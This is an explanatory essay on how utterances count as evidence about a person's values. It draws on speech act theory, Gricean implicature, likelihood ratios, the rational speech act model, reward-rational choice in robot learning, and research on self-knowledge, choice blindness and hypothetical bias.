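# Which kinds of utterance count as evidence about what a person values

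## What can people be doing when they talk about what they want?

People can say "I'd kill for a quiet weekend" for different reasons, and the words alone don't show which one applies. If a friend has just asked what the speaker would like for a birthday, the sentence is a report, exaggerated but sincere. If the speaker's partner is about to invite six people to stay, it is a hint. If a manager has just sent round Saturday work for the fourth week in a row, it is a complaint, and the speaker might be happy with a loud weekend as long as it was free of work. A retired man in a village where nothing ever happens can say it as a joke, because his weekends are already quiet.

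Each of these is a separate utterance, a particular use of words by a particular speaker on a particular occasion. A speech act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as asserting, ordering, thanking or promising. Philosophers of language separate the content of an utterance from its force, which is the kind of speech act it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the difference with "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Different sentences can also have the same content but differ in force, as "Shut the door!", "Is the door shut?" and "The door is shut" do. To learn what a person values from what they say, a friend or a computer program needs to identify both the content and the force correctly.

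### Saying, doing and bringing about

Much of the vocabulary for this comes from *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the published version of the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's 1955 Harvard lectures. Austin separated three acts that a speaker can perform with one utterance. The locutionary act is saying certain words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, and force belongs to this act. The perlocutionary act is affecting listeners' feelings, thoughts or actions by saying them.

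In Austin's example, a man says "Shoot her!" The locutionary act is saying those words, with "her" referring to a particular woman. The illocutionary act is urging, advising or ordering the hearer to shoot. If the hearer is persuaded, persuading is the perlocutionary act. Austin's rough test for telling illocutionary from perlocutionary acts is whether a speaker can perform the act by saying that they are performing it. A speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that", but can't convince someone by saying "I convince you that".

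The partner's hint about the weekend may lead to a cancelled invitation, a guilty silence or a row. These effects depend on the hearer as much as on the speaker, who may have intended none of them, so they are a poor guide to what the speaker cares about. The illocutionary act, which is what the speaker does in saying the words, is a better guide. Austin thought philosophers had neglected it because they had long assumed that the purpose of a statement was to describe some fact. With some reservations, he named the failure to consider other purposes the "descriptive" fallacy. A program that classifies every sentence about wanting as a description of the speaker's wants makes the same mistake.

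### Five kinds of speech act

Austin also sorted illocutionary acts into five groups, but only tentatively. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), the American philosopher John Searle objected that Austin had sorted English verbs rather than acts, and without a consistent principle. Searle proposed five different classes, based mainly on the point of the act, the state of mind the speaker expresses, and what he called direction of fit.

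Searle illustrates direction of fit with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the checkout the two lists are identical. But if the man has picked up pork chops where both lists have "bacon", the detective can fix the mistake by correcting his list, which is meant to record what the man took. The husband can't fix it that way, because his shopping is supposed to match his list. Requests and promises work like the husband's list, and assertions work like the detective's.

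The state of mind is the one a speaker presents themselves as having in performing the act, which Searle calls the sincerity condition. A speaker can express a state without having it, as a liar does with a belief. Although people often make promises they don't intend to keep, "I promise to come, but I don't intend to" sounds odd because the speaker expresses an intention and then denies having it. The table gives the five classes, with examples a train passenger might say.

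| Class | What the speaker does | Example | Sincerity condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertives | Commits to something's being true | "I like the window seat better than the aisle." | Belief that it is true |
| Directives | Tries to get the hearer to do something | "Put me by the window, please." | Desire that the hearer do it |
| Commissives | Commits to a future action | "I'll pay the extra for a window seat." | Intention to do it |
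| Expressives | Shows a feeling about something both sides take as fact | "Thank you for getting me the window seat." | The feeling itself, here gratitude |
| Declarations | Makes something so by declaring it | "I cancel my booking." | None |

Searle classes complaints as assertives (which he first called "representatives"), treating them as assertions that bear on the speaker's interests. But a complaint also shows displeasure, so for anyone trying to learn what the speaker cares about, it fits better with thanks and praise.

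Declarations, in the last row, usually work only inside an institution (a railway's booking system, a church, a court) and only when the speaker holds the right position in it. Under those conditions, a declaration works whatever the speaker feels. A passenger who cancels because the fare is too high loses the seat even if they still badly want to travel. Searle observes that a person who nominates a candidate cannot lie in doing so. Verdicts are the exception. An umpire who calls a player out can lie, because the call claims that the player really was out as well as making it so for the purposes of the game. Many declarations are explicit performatives, utterances such as "I resign" that bring about what they name.

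For learning what people want, the important contrast is between directives, such as requests, and assertives, such as reports. Someone who sincerely makes a request has the desire it expresses, but someone who sincerely reports a desire may only believe they have it. A passenger who says "Put me by the window, please", and means it, wants the clerk to do so. A passenger who says "I like the window seat better", and means it, believes that they like it better, but that belief can be wrong. They may have said for years that they are a window person and still be happier on the aisle, where they can stretch their legs.

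A request expresses a narrow desire, that this hearer do this thing, and the reason for it may lie elsewhere, so requests are not necessarily better evidence than assertions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) similarly notes that whether someone would rather have a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Someone who orders bricks need not care about the bricks themselves. An assertion such as "I like to see the mountains" can state the reason, which a bare order leaves out.

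Searle's class of directives is also broad enough to include advice and permission, though he admits that permission lifts a restriction and is not strictly an attempt to get anyone to do anything. A parent who says "You can have the last slice" may have wanted to eat it themselves.

None of the five classes accounts for the retired man's joke, because Austin deliberately left such cases out. If an actor makes a promise on stage, or a poet puts one in a poem, the promise is "hollow or void". Austin called such uses "parasitic" on the normal one, and joking belongs with them. A person can jokingly order, promise or give thanks, so joking is not a sixth kind of act.

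Joking is not a form of insincerity either. For Austin, someone who promises without intending to keep the promise has still promised, but has abused the procedure. The insincere promiser wants the hearer to believe the intention is there, while the joker expects the hearer to see that it isn't. It is therefore a mistake to ask whether the joker really has the state of mind the words would normally express, though the joke may still have come from something the joker cares about. Working out what that is requires an account of non-serious speech, which Austin did not try to give.

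### What a speaker conveys without saying it

The hint raises a different difficulty, because the speaker means it seriously but never says what matters. *Logic and Conversation*, by the British philosopher H. P. Grice (1975), gives the standard account of how hearers work out what such a speaker means. Grice treats conversation as, to some degree, a joint effort. People expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point, which Grice calls the cooperative principle. The principle covers more specific maxims: give as much information as the exchange needs, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

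In an example from Grice, a motorist standing beside a car that obviously will not move says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has said only that the garage exists, but that would be no use to the motorist if the passer-by thought it was shut or had no petrol to sell. Since there is no sign that the passer-by is being unhelpful, and the passer-by knows the motorist can work all this out, the answer also conveys that the garage is open, or at least may be, and sells petrol. Grice calls what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature.

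An implicature is not part of what the speaker has said, so the statement can be true while the implicature is false. The speaker can also take an implicature back. The passer-by could add "but it may have closed by now" without contradiction.

The weekend hint works by the same steps. One partner asks "Shall I invite your cousins?" and the other replies "I'd kill for a quiet weekend." Taken literally, the reply doesn't answer the question. It is relevant only if it bears on the invitation, and the obvious reading is a no, though how firm a no is harder to say. Grice allows that several explanations may make sense of a remark equally well, and that what the speaker conveys is then correspondingly indefinite. Here the speaker might mean "not this weekend" or "yes, if they stay at a hotel". A listener who concluded that the speaker dislikes the cousins would be going well beyond the evidence.

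Philosophers disagree about whether a hint like this is a request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who asks a smoker whether they intend to quit. The questioner may be suggesting that the smoker should quit, or may only be revealing a hope that they will, which arguably is not a speech act. The encyclopedia also discusses Bertolet, who argued in 1994 that every supposed indirect request can be understood in the second way. The dispute matters less to a hearer who wants to know what the speaker would like than to one who needs to know what they have been asked to do, because the speaker has the same wish on either view.

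### Values, preferences, desires and moods

So far "what the speaker wants" has covered several distinct things. A desire is a pull towards something, and it may pass within hours. A preference ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as a subjective comparison, of the form "A prefers X to Y", and contrasts it with terms such as "is desired", which assess one thing on its own. A value is something a person cares about in a lasting way, even on days when they feel no particular desire for it. A mood is a passing state, such as gloom or irritability, that affects a person's reactions to nearly everything but isn't a wish for anything in particular.

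Suppose an accountant says the weekend sentence in the last week of tax season. The accountant's mood is exhaustion, and their desire is for two days without visitors. They probably have a preference for a quiet weekend over one with guests, but we can't tell from the sentence how they would compare a quiet weekend with, say, a free trip to Lisbon. Their values may be quite different, since someone who cares about friendship more than almost anything else could still want no phone calls this week. A listener who wrote down "values solitude" would be mistaking the effect of a bad week for a character trait.

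Sometimes the ranking a listener wants does not exist. Someone who knows which of five things they like best has no need to rank the other four. A person may also be unable to make some comparisons at all. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of comparing the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda. Most people would give some answer if pressed, but that answer probably would not report a preference they already had.

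### Taking someone's word for it

A preference learner is a system that estimates what a person prefers or values from what the person says and does. Examples include a music service that picks the next song and a chatbot whose developers adjust it to fit users' ratings. A friend choosing a birthday present makes the same kind of estimate. A learner that looked only at choices would miss a lot, because people also talk about many things they never get to choose between. The economist Paul Samuelson made a more radical proposal in 1938, to define preferences by choices without referring to mental states at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not followed him.

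The simplest way to use what people say is to believe it. Philosophers call this relying on testimony, a term they use for any case of learning something by taking another person's word for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, most philosophers hold that a speaker has to assert something in order to testify to it. On this view, an order or a word of thanks is not testimony about what the speaker wants, even if a hearer can learn a lot from it.

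The entry also describes Jennifer Lackey's account, which distinguishes two senses of testimony. A speaker testifies in the first sense by reasonably intending to convey information, and in the second if a hearer reasonably takes the speaker's words to convey it. Someone grumbling at their desk may not intend to inform anyone, but a colleague can still learn from the words that there is too much work.

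Philosophers have long disagreed about how far hearers may trust testimony. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while their opponents hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is some reason not to. Talk about one's own tastes should be an easy case for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that our friends are probably very reliable about what music they like, and much less reliable about politics.

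A hearer has to know that a speaker is reporting their tastes before relying on the utterance as a report. A hearer who doesn't know this can still treat the utterance as a sign, and ask what would lead a person to say it just then. For example, a colleague who hears a manager say "I'd kill for a quiet weekend" doesn't take the words literally, but still learns something about the manager.

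## How does an utterance become evidence about values?

A colleague who hears a manager say "I'd kill for a quiet weekend" compares possible explanations, perhaps without noticing. An exhausted manager would be quite likely to say it on a Friday afternoon, much more so than one just back from a fortnight's holiday, so exhaustion is the better guess.

The likelihood ratio puts a comparison like this into numbers. It is the probability that a speaker would say these words here if they held a certain value, divided by the probability that they would say them if they did not:

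$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(u \mid v, \text{context})}{P(u \mid \text{not } v, \text{context})}$$

In this formula, $u$ is the utterance, $v$ is the value (or preference, or anything else the learner wants to find out about the speaker), and the vertical bar means "given". A ratio above 1 is evidence for the value, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence either way. How confident the learner should be after the utterance also depends on the prior, which is the probability of $v$ before the utterance. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the utterance are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

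Suppose a diner asks whether the soup contains meat stock. One diner in ten is a vegetarian, and vegetarians ask this 30% of the time, while other diners ask it 2% of the time (all invented figures). The ratio of the two rates is 15, so the question raises the odds that the diner is a vegetarian from 1:9 to 15:9, and the probability from one in ten to five in eight.

The diner's question is evidence about their values even though it isn't testimony about them, because the ratio doesn't depend on whether the speaker asserted something or meant to inform anyone. An order, an oath, thanks or a joke can therefore also be evidence, provided that people who hold the value are more likely to say it than people who don't. Silence can be evidence too, but here it is weak, because not asking about the stock lowers the probability that a diner is vegetarian only from 10% to about 7%.

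Some philosophers and statisticians would use the ratio without a prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes this view, likelihoodism, which limits inductive logic to how far evidence supports one hypothesis over another, and only where the likelihoods are completely objective. Rolls of a die might meet that standard, but utterances rarely will, because nobody has measured, for example, how often vegetarians ask about soup. A friend who has to book a restaurant also needs to know how probable it is that the diner is a vegetarian, and that requires a prior, even a rough one. The friend can multiply the ratios from several utterances only if the utterances are independent, which repeated statements by one speaker seldom are.

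### Sincere and worthless

A sincere utterance can also have a ratio of about 1. Nearly every parent would sincerely agree that they don't want their children to get hurt, so a listener who hears one parent say this learns almost nothing that distinguishes that parent from others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, gives a less innocent example in the essay *Applause Lights*. At a 2007 conference, a speaker called for "democratic, multinational development" of AI. Yudkowsky asked which of two projects would be more democratic: a consortium of democracies, with the usual lobbying, or a few rebels whose AI polled everyone in the world and did whatever the majority said. The speaker dismissed both and suggested something like the Human Genome Project. When asked how interest groups would settle their conflicts in such a project, the speaker said "I don't know." Yudkowsky concluded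 that the word "democratic" had worked like the sign that cues a studio audience to clap.

Yudkowsky proposes testing such sentences by reversing them. "We shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI" sounds abnormal, so "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI" probably conveys nothing new. This test is useful but rough, because it shows whether anyone would say the opposite, while the ratio depends on whether people without the value would say the same thing. "We mustn't forget the night cleaners" sounds just as odd in reverse. But at a meeting about moving offices, most people would not think to mention the cleaners, so the remark is decent evidence that the speaker cares about them. Yudkowsky allows for something like this, noting that a platitude can introduce a topic or criticise a lopsided proposal.

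### What else could the speaker have said?

To work out a ratio, a learner needs some idea of how people with different values choose their words. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general recipe. They consider a robot that is trying to learn a person's reward function, a rule that scores each course of action by how much the person wants it. The robot treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that the person tends to pick options that lead to high scores but sometimes slips. In the simplest case, where each option leads to one definite course of action, the probability of choosing option $o$ from the set $O$ is

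$$P(o \mid r, O) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(o))\big)}{\sum_{o' \in O} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(o'))\big)}$$

The reward function is $r$. The function $\psi$, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding, links each option to what the robot would do in response, because a sentence has no score of its own. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. At zero they pick at random, and as it grows they come closer to always picking the best option. The denominator sums the same quantity over everything the person could have done, including what they did.

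Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by supposing that people settle for a good enough option, falling short of the best by some average amount. The formula follows if the learner assumes nothing else about how people choose. The method covers many kinds of behaviour. When someone switches a robot off, for instance, the options were to switch it off or leave it alone, so the robot can infer that the person preferred it to stop rather than do whatever it was about to do.

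A listener should not take language too literally, because the speaker could have said other things. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still. But someone who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have told it to, as Jeon and colleagues point out, so a robot that responds by doing nothing has misunderstood.

The strength of the evidence can depend heavily on the options the speaker had. Suppose a guest says "Tea, please", and the host wants to know whether the guest likes tea better than coffee. Each guest's favourite drink scores 3, the other drink 1 and no drink 0, and $\beta$ is 1. If the host had offered both drinks, a tea-lover would ask for tea with a probability of 0.84 and a coffee-lover with a probability of 0.11, a ratio of about 7.4. If the coffee had run out and the guest knew it, the probabilities would be 0.95 and 0.73, a ratio of about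 1.3. A learner that starts at even odds should then give a probability of 0.57 that the guest prefers tea. If it wrongly assumes that coffee was available, it gives 0.88.

Jeon and colleagues warn about this risk because a learner usually has to guess what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies the ways a robot can guess wrongly and compares how these mistakes affect what it infers. The effect depends on the kind of mistake, and some kinds neither help nor harm on average.

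### The rational speech act model

Jeon and colleagues say their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech act model, in which a listener infers meaning by asking why a speaker would choose these words over others. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the model in 2012. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes it as a direct formalisation of Grice's account of how hearers work out what speakers mean. The model has three layers.

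At the bottom is a literal listener, $L_0$, who takes words at face value. If $s$ is a possible state of the world, and $T(u, s)$ is 1 when the utterance is true in that state and 0 when it is false, then

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto T(u, s)\, P(s)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". To get the probabilities, we calculate the right-hand side for every state, then scale the results to add up to 1. This listener only rules out the states in which the utterance would be false.

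Above the literal listener is a speaker, $S_1$, who knows the state and wants the literal listener to believe in it:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\big[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)\big]\Big)$$

Here $C(u)$ is a penalty on the utterance, such as for the effort of a long sentence, and $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in the robot's formula. The speaker favours words that are true, informative and easy to say. These properties correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner.

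The pragmatic listener, $L_1$, hears the words and reasons backwards to the states that would have led such a speaker to choose them:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s)\, P(s)$$

Scontras and colleagues illustrate the three steps with a game from Frank and Goodman's work. On a table are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker must pick out one of them with a single word. A literal listener who hears "blue" thinks the two blue objects are equally likely. A speaker who means the blue circle therefore does better with "circle", which always identifies it, than with "blue", which works half the time. With $\alpha$ at 1 and equal costs, this speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. No single word identifies the blue square for certain, so a speaker who means it says "blue" and "square" equally often. A pragmatic listener who began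 with no expectation either way compares these probabilities of hearing "blue", a half for the blue square and a third for the circle, and gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

The state can also be the speaker's own attitude. Suppose a guest is equally likely to like a dish or to love it. The guest can say "I like it", which is literally true in both cases, or "I love it", which is true only in the second. By the same arithmetic, a guest who loves the dish says "I like it" one time in three, and a guest who only likes it says so every time. A pragmatic listener who hears "I like it" should therefore infer, at odds of three to one, that the guest only likes the dish.

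The equations are equivalent in form, but the standard speaker tries to give the listener accurate beliefs, whereas the person in Jeon and colleagues' recipe tries to get a robot to behave well. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) explicitly make this change in *How to talk so AI will learn*, where the speaker chooses words to bring the listener the highest rewards. The two aims can conflict, since an exaggerated warning might improve a robot's behaviour while giving it a false belief.

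Someone has to decide which other utterances the speaker was considering. A laboratory game may allow only four words, but in ordinary conversation there are indefinitely many things to say, and Scontras and colleagues report no settled best practice for choosing the alternatives. Researchers often write the list by hand, which makes it hard to apply a model beyond the examples they had in mind. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) used language models to generate the alternatives and kept the reasoning steps as explicit rules. The language models reliably proposed suitable alternatives but were less dependable at evaluating them. They did better at intuitive judgements than at judgements of theoretical or formal measures.

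The basic model's biggest limitation for learning about values is that its speaker never says anything literally false. A longer list of alternatives would not fix this. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) prove in *(RSA)^2* that the pragmatic listener gives zero probability to any meaning that the words, taken literally, rule out. If someone looks out at a blizzard and says "The weather is amazing", this listener concludes that the speaker thinks the weather is amazing.

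### Allowing for force

One remedy is to treat force as a hidden variable, something a listener cannot observe but has to allow for. The probability of the utterance then becomes a sum over the forces $f$ that it might have:

$$P(u \mid v, \text{context}) = \sum_f P(f \mid v, \text{context})\; P(u \mid v, f, \text{context})$$

For each force, the learner estimates how likely someone with this value is to speak with that force in this context, and how likely they would then be to use these words. The learner multiplies the two numbers, then adds the products for all the forces. "Force" is used broadly here. Insincerity and irony are not separate kinds of speech act, but sincere reports, polite untruths and ironic remarks need separate terms in the sum because people with different values produce them.

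Grammar is a poor guide to which term applies. *DRInQ* (2026), an evaluation of how implicatures change with context, uses four of Searle's classes to label what a speaker is doing with a question. It notes that a question can insult, warn or invite.

Earlier work also uses sums of this form. *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?* uses a separate language model for each of 42 types of dialogue act, units much like speech acts. To get the probability of some words given a broader class, it adds up their probabilities under each type in that class, weighted by how common the type is. Sumers and colleagues do something similar for a listener who doesn't know how far ahead the speaker is thinking. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues sum over rhetorical strategies such as irony and hyperbole, which is one of several ways to extend the rational speech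 act model to non-literal language.

The force of an utterance can itself depend on what the speaker values, because people who want different things choose different kinds of act. Jeon and colleagues make a similar point about feedback to robots, which they call meta-choice. In one of their simulations, a person could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off, and every possible correction ran through lava. When the person switched it off, a robot that took into account the rejected option of correcting it became more confident that lava was bad. This inference depends on the person having weighed both kinds of feedback. When the simulated person chose between them at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate ended up with badly distorted beliefs. The same risk arises between neighbours. A tenant who threatens to call the police, when they could have asked for the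 music to be turned down, may be showing how much the noise bothers them, or may just have a short temper.

### "I love early meetings"

An example with invented numbers shows how much the hidden variable can matter. A new colleague says "I love early meetings." Before the remark, the probability that the colleague likes early meetings was 0.3. People who like them say this sincerely with probability 0.20, while people who don't like them say it with probability 0.01 out of politeness and 0.10 in irony. The table splits each of the last three probabilities into the two factors in the sum.

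| Speaker | Way of speaking | Probability of speaking this way | Probability of these words if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes early meetings | Sincere report | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Doesn't like them | Polite untruth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Doesn't like them | Irony | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The remaining probability belongs to occasions when the person says something else or nothing.

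A learner that ignores irony compares 0.20 with 0.01, a ratio of 20. With the prior, it gets

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.20}{0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.7 \times 0.01} \approx 0.90$$

A learner that allows for irony compares 0.20 with 0.11, a ratio of about 1.8, and gets

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.20}{0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.7 \times 0.11} \approx 0.44$$

The first learner would book the colleague for eight o'clock. The second would put the probability that the colleague likes early meetings at 0.44, up from 0.3 before the remark, so dislike would still be slightly more likely. The remark is therefore weak evidence for what it literally says. If people who dislike early meetings made it ironically with a probability of 0.19, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the remark would not be evidence either way. At any higher probability, it would be evidence of dislike.

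A learner should keep track of its uncertainty about an utterance's force when it draws conclusions about values. In the same example, the remark has a 0.51 probability of being ironic, 0.44 of being a sincere report and 0.05 of being a polite untruth. A program that settled on the most probable reading would conclude that the colleague certainly dislikes early meetings, even though the probability of irony is barely above one half. Mistakes about force are also common. *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* reports that a statistical model labelled dialogue acts correctly 71% of the time from written transcripts, compared with 84% for humans.

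The sentence has no fixed ratio, because these probabilities depend on the context. If the colleague had written "I love early meetings" on a form asking when staff would like to meet, irony would be much rarer, since it could lead to a year of early meetings. If the probability of irony is 0.01 and the other numbers stay the same, the learner's probability rises to 0.81. Irony would also be rare in a job interview, but an applicant who hates early meetings has a good reason to claim to love them. If such applicants make that claim with a probability of 0.15, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the learner's probability ends at 0.36, barely above where it started.

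## How much does a plain statement such as "I value honesty" show?

How much the statement "I value honesty" shows depends on whether the speaker is sincere and whether they know their own values. A job applicant who hates early meetings but claims to love them is lying. Someone who says "I value honesty" can also be sincere but wrong, because people can have false beliefs about their own values.

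Suppose that the speaker's belief matches the value with probability $a$, that the statement matches the belief with probability $b$, and that errors are equally likely in both directions. Someone who values honesty may say so because they know it and report it truthfully. More rarely, they may be wrong about themselves and then misreport that too, so that the two errors cancel out. Counting both routes gives

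$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}{(1-a)b + a(1-b)}$$

If people are right about whether they value honesty 80% of the time, and what they say matches what they believe 90% of the time (invented figures), then someone who values honesty is about 2.8 times as likely to say "I value honesty" as someone who doesn't (0.74 divided by 0.26). With perfect self-knowledge, the ratio would be 9. With perfect sincerity, it would be only 4, because a sincere speaker would still be wrong about themselves one time in five. Repetition can't raise the ratio above 4, because every repetition depends on the same belief. Saying it twice, with a separate chance of insincerity each time, raises the ratio to 3.8, and a hundred repetitions would only bring it closer to 4.

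People probably think they value honesty when they don't more often than the reverse, because most people would like to think they are honest. Suppose 95% of people who value honesty believe that they do, but so do 60% of people who don't, and people still say what they believe 90% of the time. People who value honesty are then only about 1.5 times as likely to say "I value honesty" as people who don't. "Honesty isn't that important to me" is stronger evidence, since people who don't value honesty are three times as likely to say it as people who do.

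### Do people know why they choose what they choose?

Psychologists have often tested self-knowledge by asking people to explain choices that the experimenters had secretly influenced. The best-known collection of such studies is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the American psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

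In another study, participants read a file about a woman and judged how likeable, sympathetic, flexible and intelligent she was. They then rated how far particular facts about her had swayed them. The experimenters had varied these facts, so they knew the real effects. Participants' ratings matched the real effects closely for intelligence (a correlation of 0.94) but hardly at all for the other three judgements (correlations between −0.31 and 0.14). Outsiders who had never seen the file guessed how such facts would affect someone. Their answers were much the same as the participants' and about as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices with the same theories they would apply to anyone else's. Critics who reanalysed the data, however, found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasons.

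Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a report as self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Preference learning needs a similar test, because a self-description that any stranger could have guessed does little to distinguish the speaker from other people.

These studies don't show how often people are wrong in general, since Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes. They also accepted that people have direct access to a great deal of private knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. The passers-by were wrong about why they thought the right-hand pair was the best, but they presumably did think so.

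"I value honesty" contains both kinds of claim. The speaker says that they approve of honesty, which they are in a good position to know. They also imply that honesty affects what they do, which is a claim about causes, like the ones the passers-by got wrong.

### When people defend a choice they didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% by any measure. When they explained a choice they had not made, they were on average as confident, detailed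 and emotional as when they explained a real one. Some praised features that only the rejected face had.

Some later studies have also found this effect, known as choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found that people in a computerised version in Singapore noticed 16.9% of the swaps at the time. Their preferences also moved towards the faces they had supposedly chosen, though the change did not last for days or weeks.

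But people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer. Participants spoke up about 56% of the swaps. When the experimenters later told them about the swaps and asked which pictures had been swapped, participants correctly identified more than four in five of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, including ones they had said nothing about. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

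If this is right, many supposedly choice-blind people knew what they had chosen and answered insincerely to go along with the experimenter. The evidence is weaker for faces, which the original experiment used. In a second study with 23 people, participants later identified only 29% of the swapped faces they had initially failed to report. Grassi and colleagues also caution that their computerised results may not fully apply to in-person card tricks.

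People may know themselves better on matters they care about, such as honesty, than when choosing between two strangers' faces. Grassi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people noticed almost all the changes to their own answers about matters such as cheating in exams. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports no such difference in these age groups. Confidence is a more consistent guide than how much people care. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people objected to swaps more often when they had been sure of their choice, so a learner has some reason to ask how sure a speaker is.

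### Values in people's own words

Psychologists usually measure values with questionnaires, which have the same two weaknesses as ordinary statements. *Values in Words* (Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) compared a standard questionnaire with what people write without a list of values in front of them. The researchers asked 767 people online to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. The participants also rated 57 items on the Schwartz Value Survey, which scores ten broad values such as tradition, achievement and benevolence.

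Software grouped words that tended to occur together into 16 value themes, including honesty, and 27 behaviour themes. The values people wrote about were associated with 14 of the behaviour themes, and the questionnaire scores with 6. Boyd and colleagues found a similar pattern in the status updates of about 130,000 Facebook users, 1,260 of whom had filled in the questionnaire.

However, the associations were weak. A value counted as linked to a behaviour if it explained at least 1% of the variation in how much people wrote about that behaviour, a correlation of 0.1. There were also sixteen themes but only ten scores, so the themes had more chances to pass this test. Behaviour was self-reported, so someone who likes writing about church could produce a match by mentioning it in both essays. For the Facebook data, Boyd and colleagues reduced this problem by removing words that appeared in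 both sets of themes, but they still relied only on people's posts.

If open essays are better evidence of people's values than questionnaires, one likely reason is that essay writers choose what to mention. Everyone who completes a questionnaire that lists honesty rates it, including people who would never have thought of it. Someone who brings up honesty in an open essay has picked it over family, faith, work and other possible topics. An unprompted "I value honesty" should therefore count for more than the same words in answer to "Do you value honesty?"

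### What people say they would pay

Economists can compare words with conduct more exactly by asking people what they would pay for something and then observing what people actually pay. The gap between the two is called hypothetical bias. Reviews find that people tend to overstate what they would pay, but estimates of how much differ. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, which covers 159 comparisons from 50 papers, found that stated payments were on average 3.2 times as high as real ones. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* used 462 observations from 87 studies and estimated that people overstated by a factor of two.

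*A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) included only studies that used the same method to get the hypothetical and the real figure. Across 83 observations from 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to real was just 1.35, but a few observations were far higher. Such extreme cases affect an average much more than a median, which may explain part of the disagreement between the reviews.

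Consistent exaggeration would do a learner little harm. If everyone gave double the true figure, the learner could halve every answer, and the ranking of what people want most would stay the same. Uneven exaggeration is worse, because the learner can't tell how far any given answer is too high. It's also unclear why what people say differs from what they do. Someone who says they would give £50 to a wildlife charity and then gives £10 may have wanted to look generous, or may have sincerely misjudged what they would do.

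### Are people reporters on their own minds?

An avowal is a statement in which a speaker gives their own present state of mind, such as "I hope she comes" or "I think it's going to rain". Some philosophers deny that the speaker looks inward, forms a belief about what is there and then reports it. We would normally find it odd to reply "How do you know you hope so?" or "Are you sure it's you who hopes it?"

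Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), explains this authority by the way people answer questions about their own attitudes. Someone who hears "Do you think it's going to rain?" looks at the sky and decides, rather than searching their mind for a belief about rain. Dorit Bar-On, in *Speaking My Mind* (2004), compares avowals to natural expressions such as a wince. On Bar-On's account, saying "I'm in pain" expresses the pain directly, as wincing does, although the sentence, unlike the wince, can be true or false.

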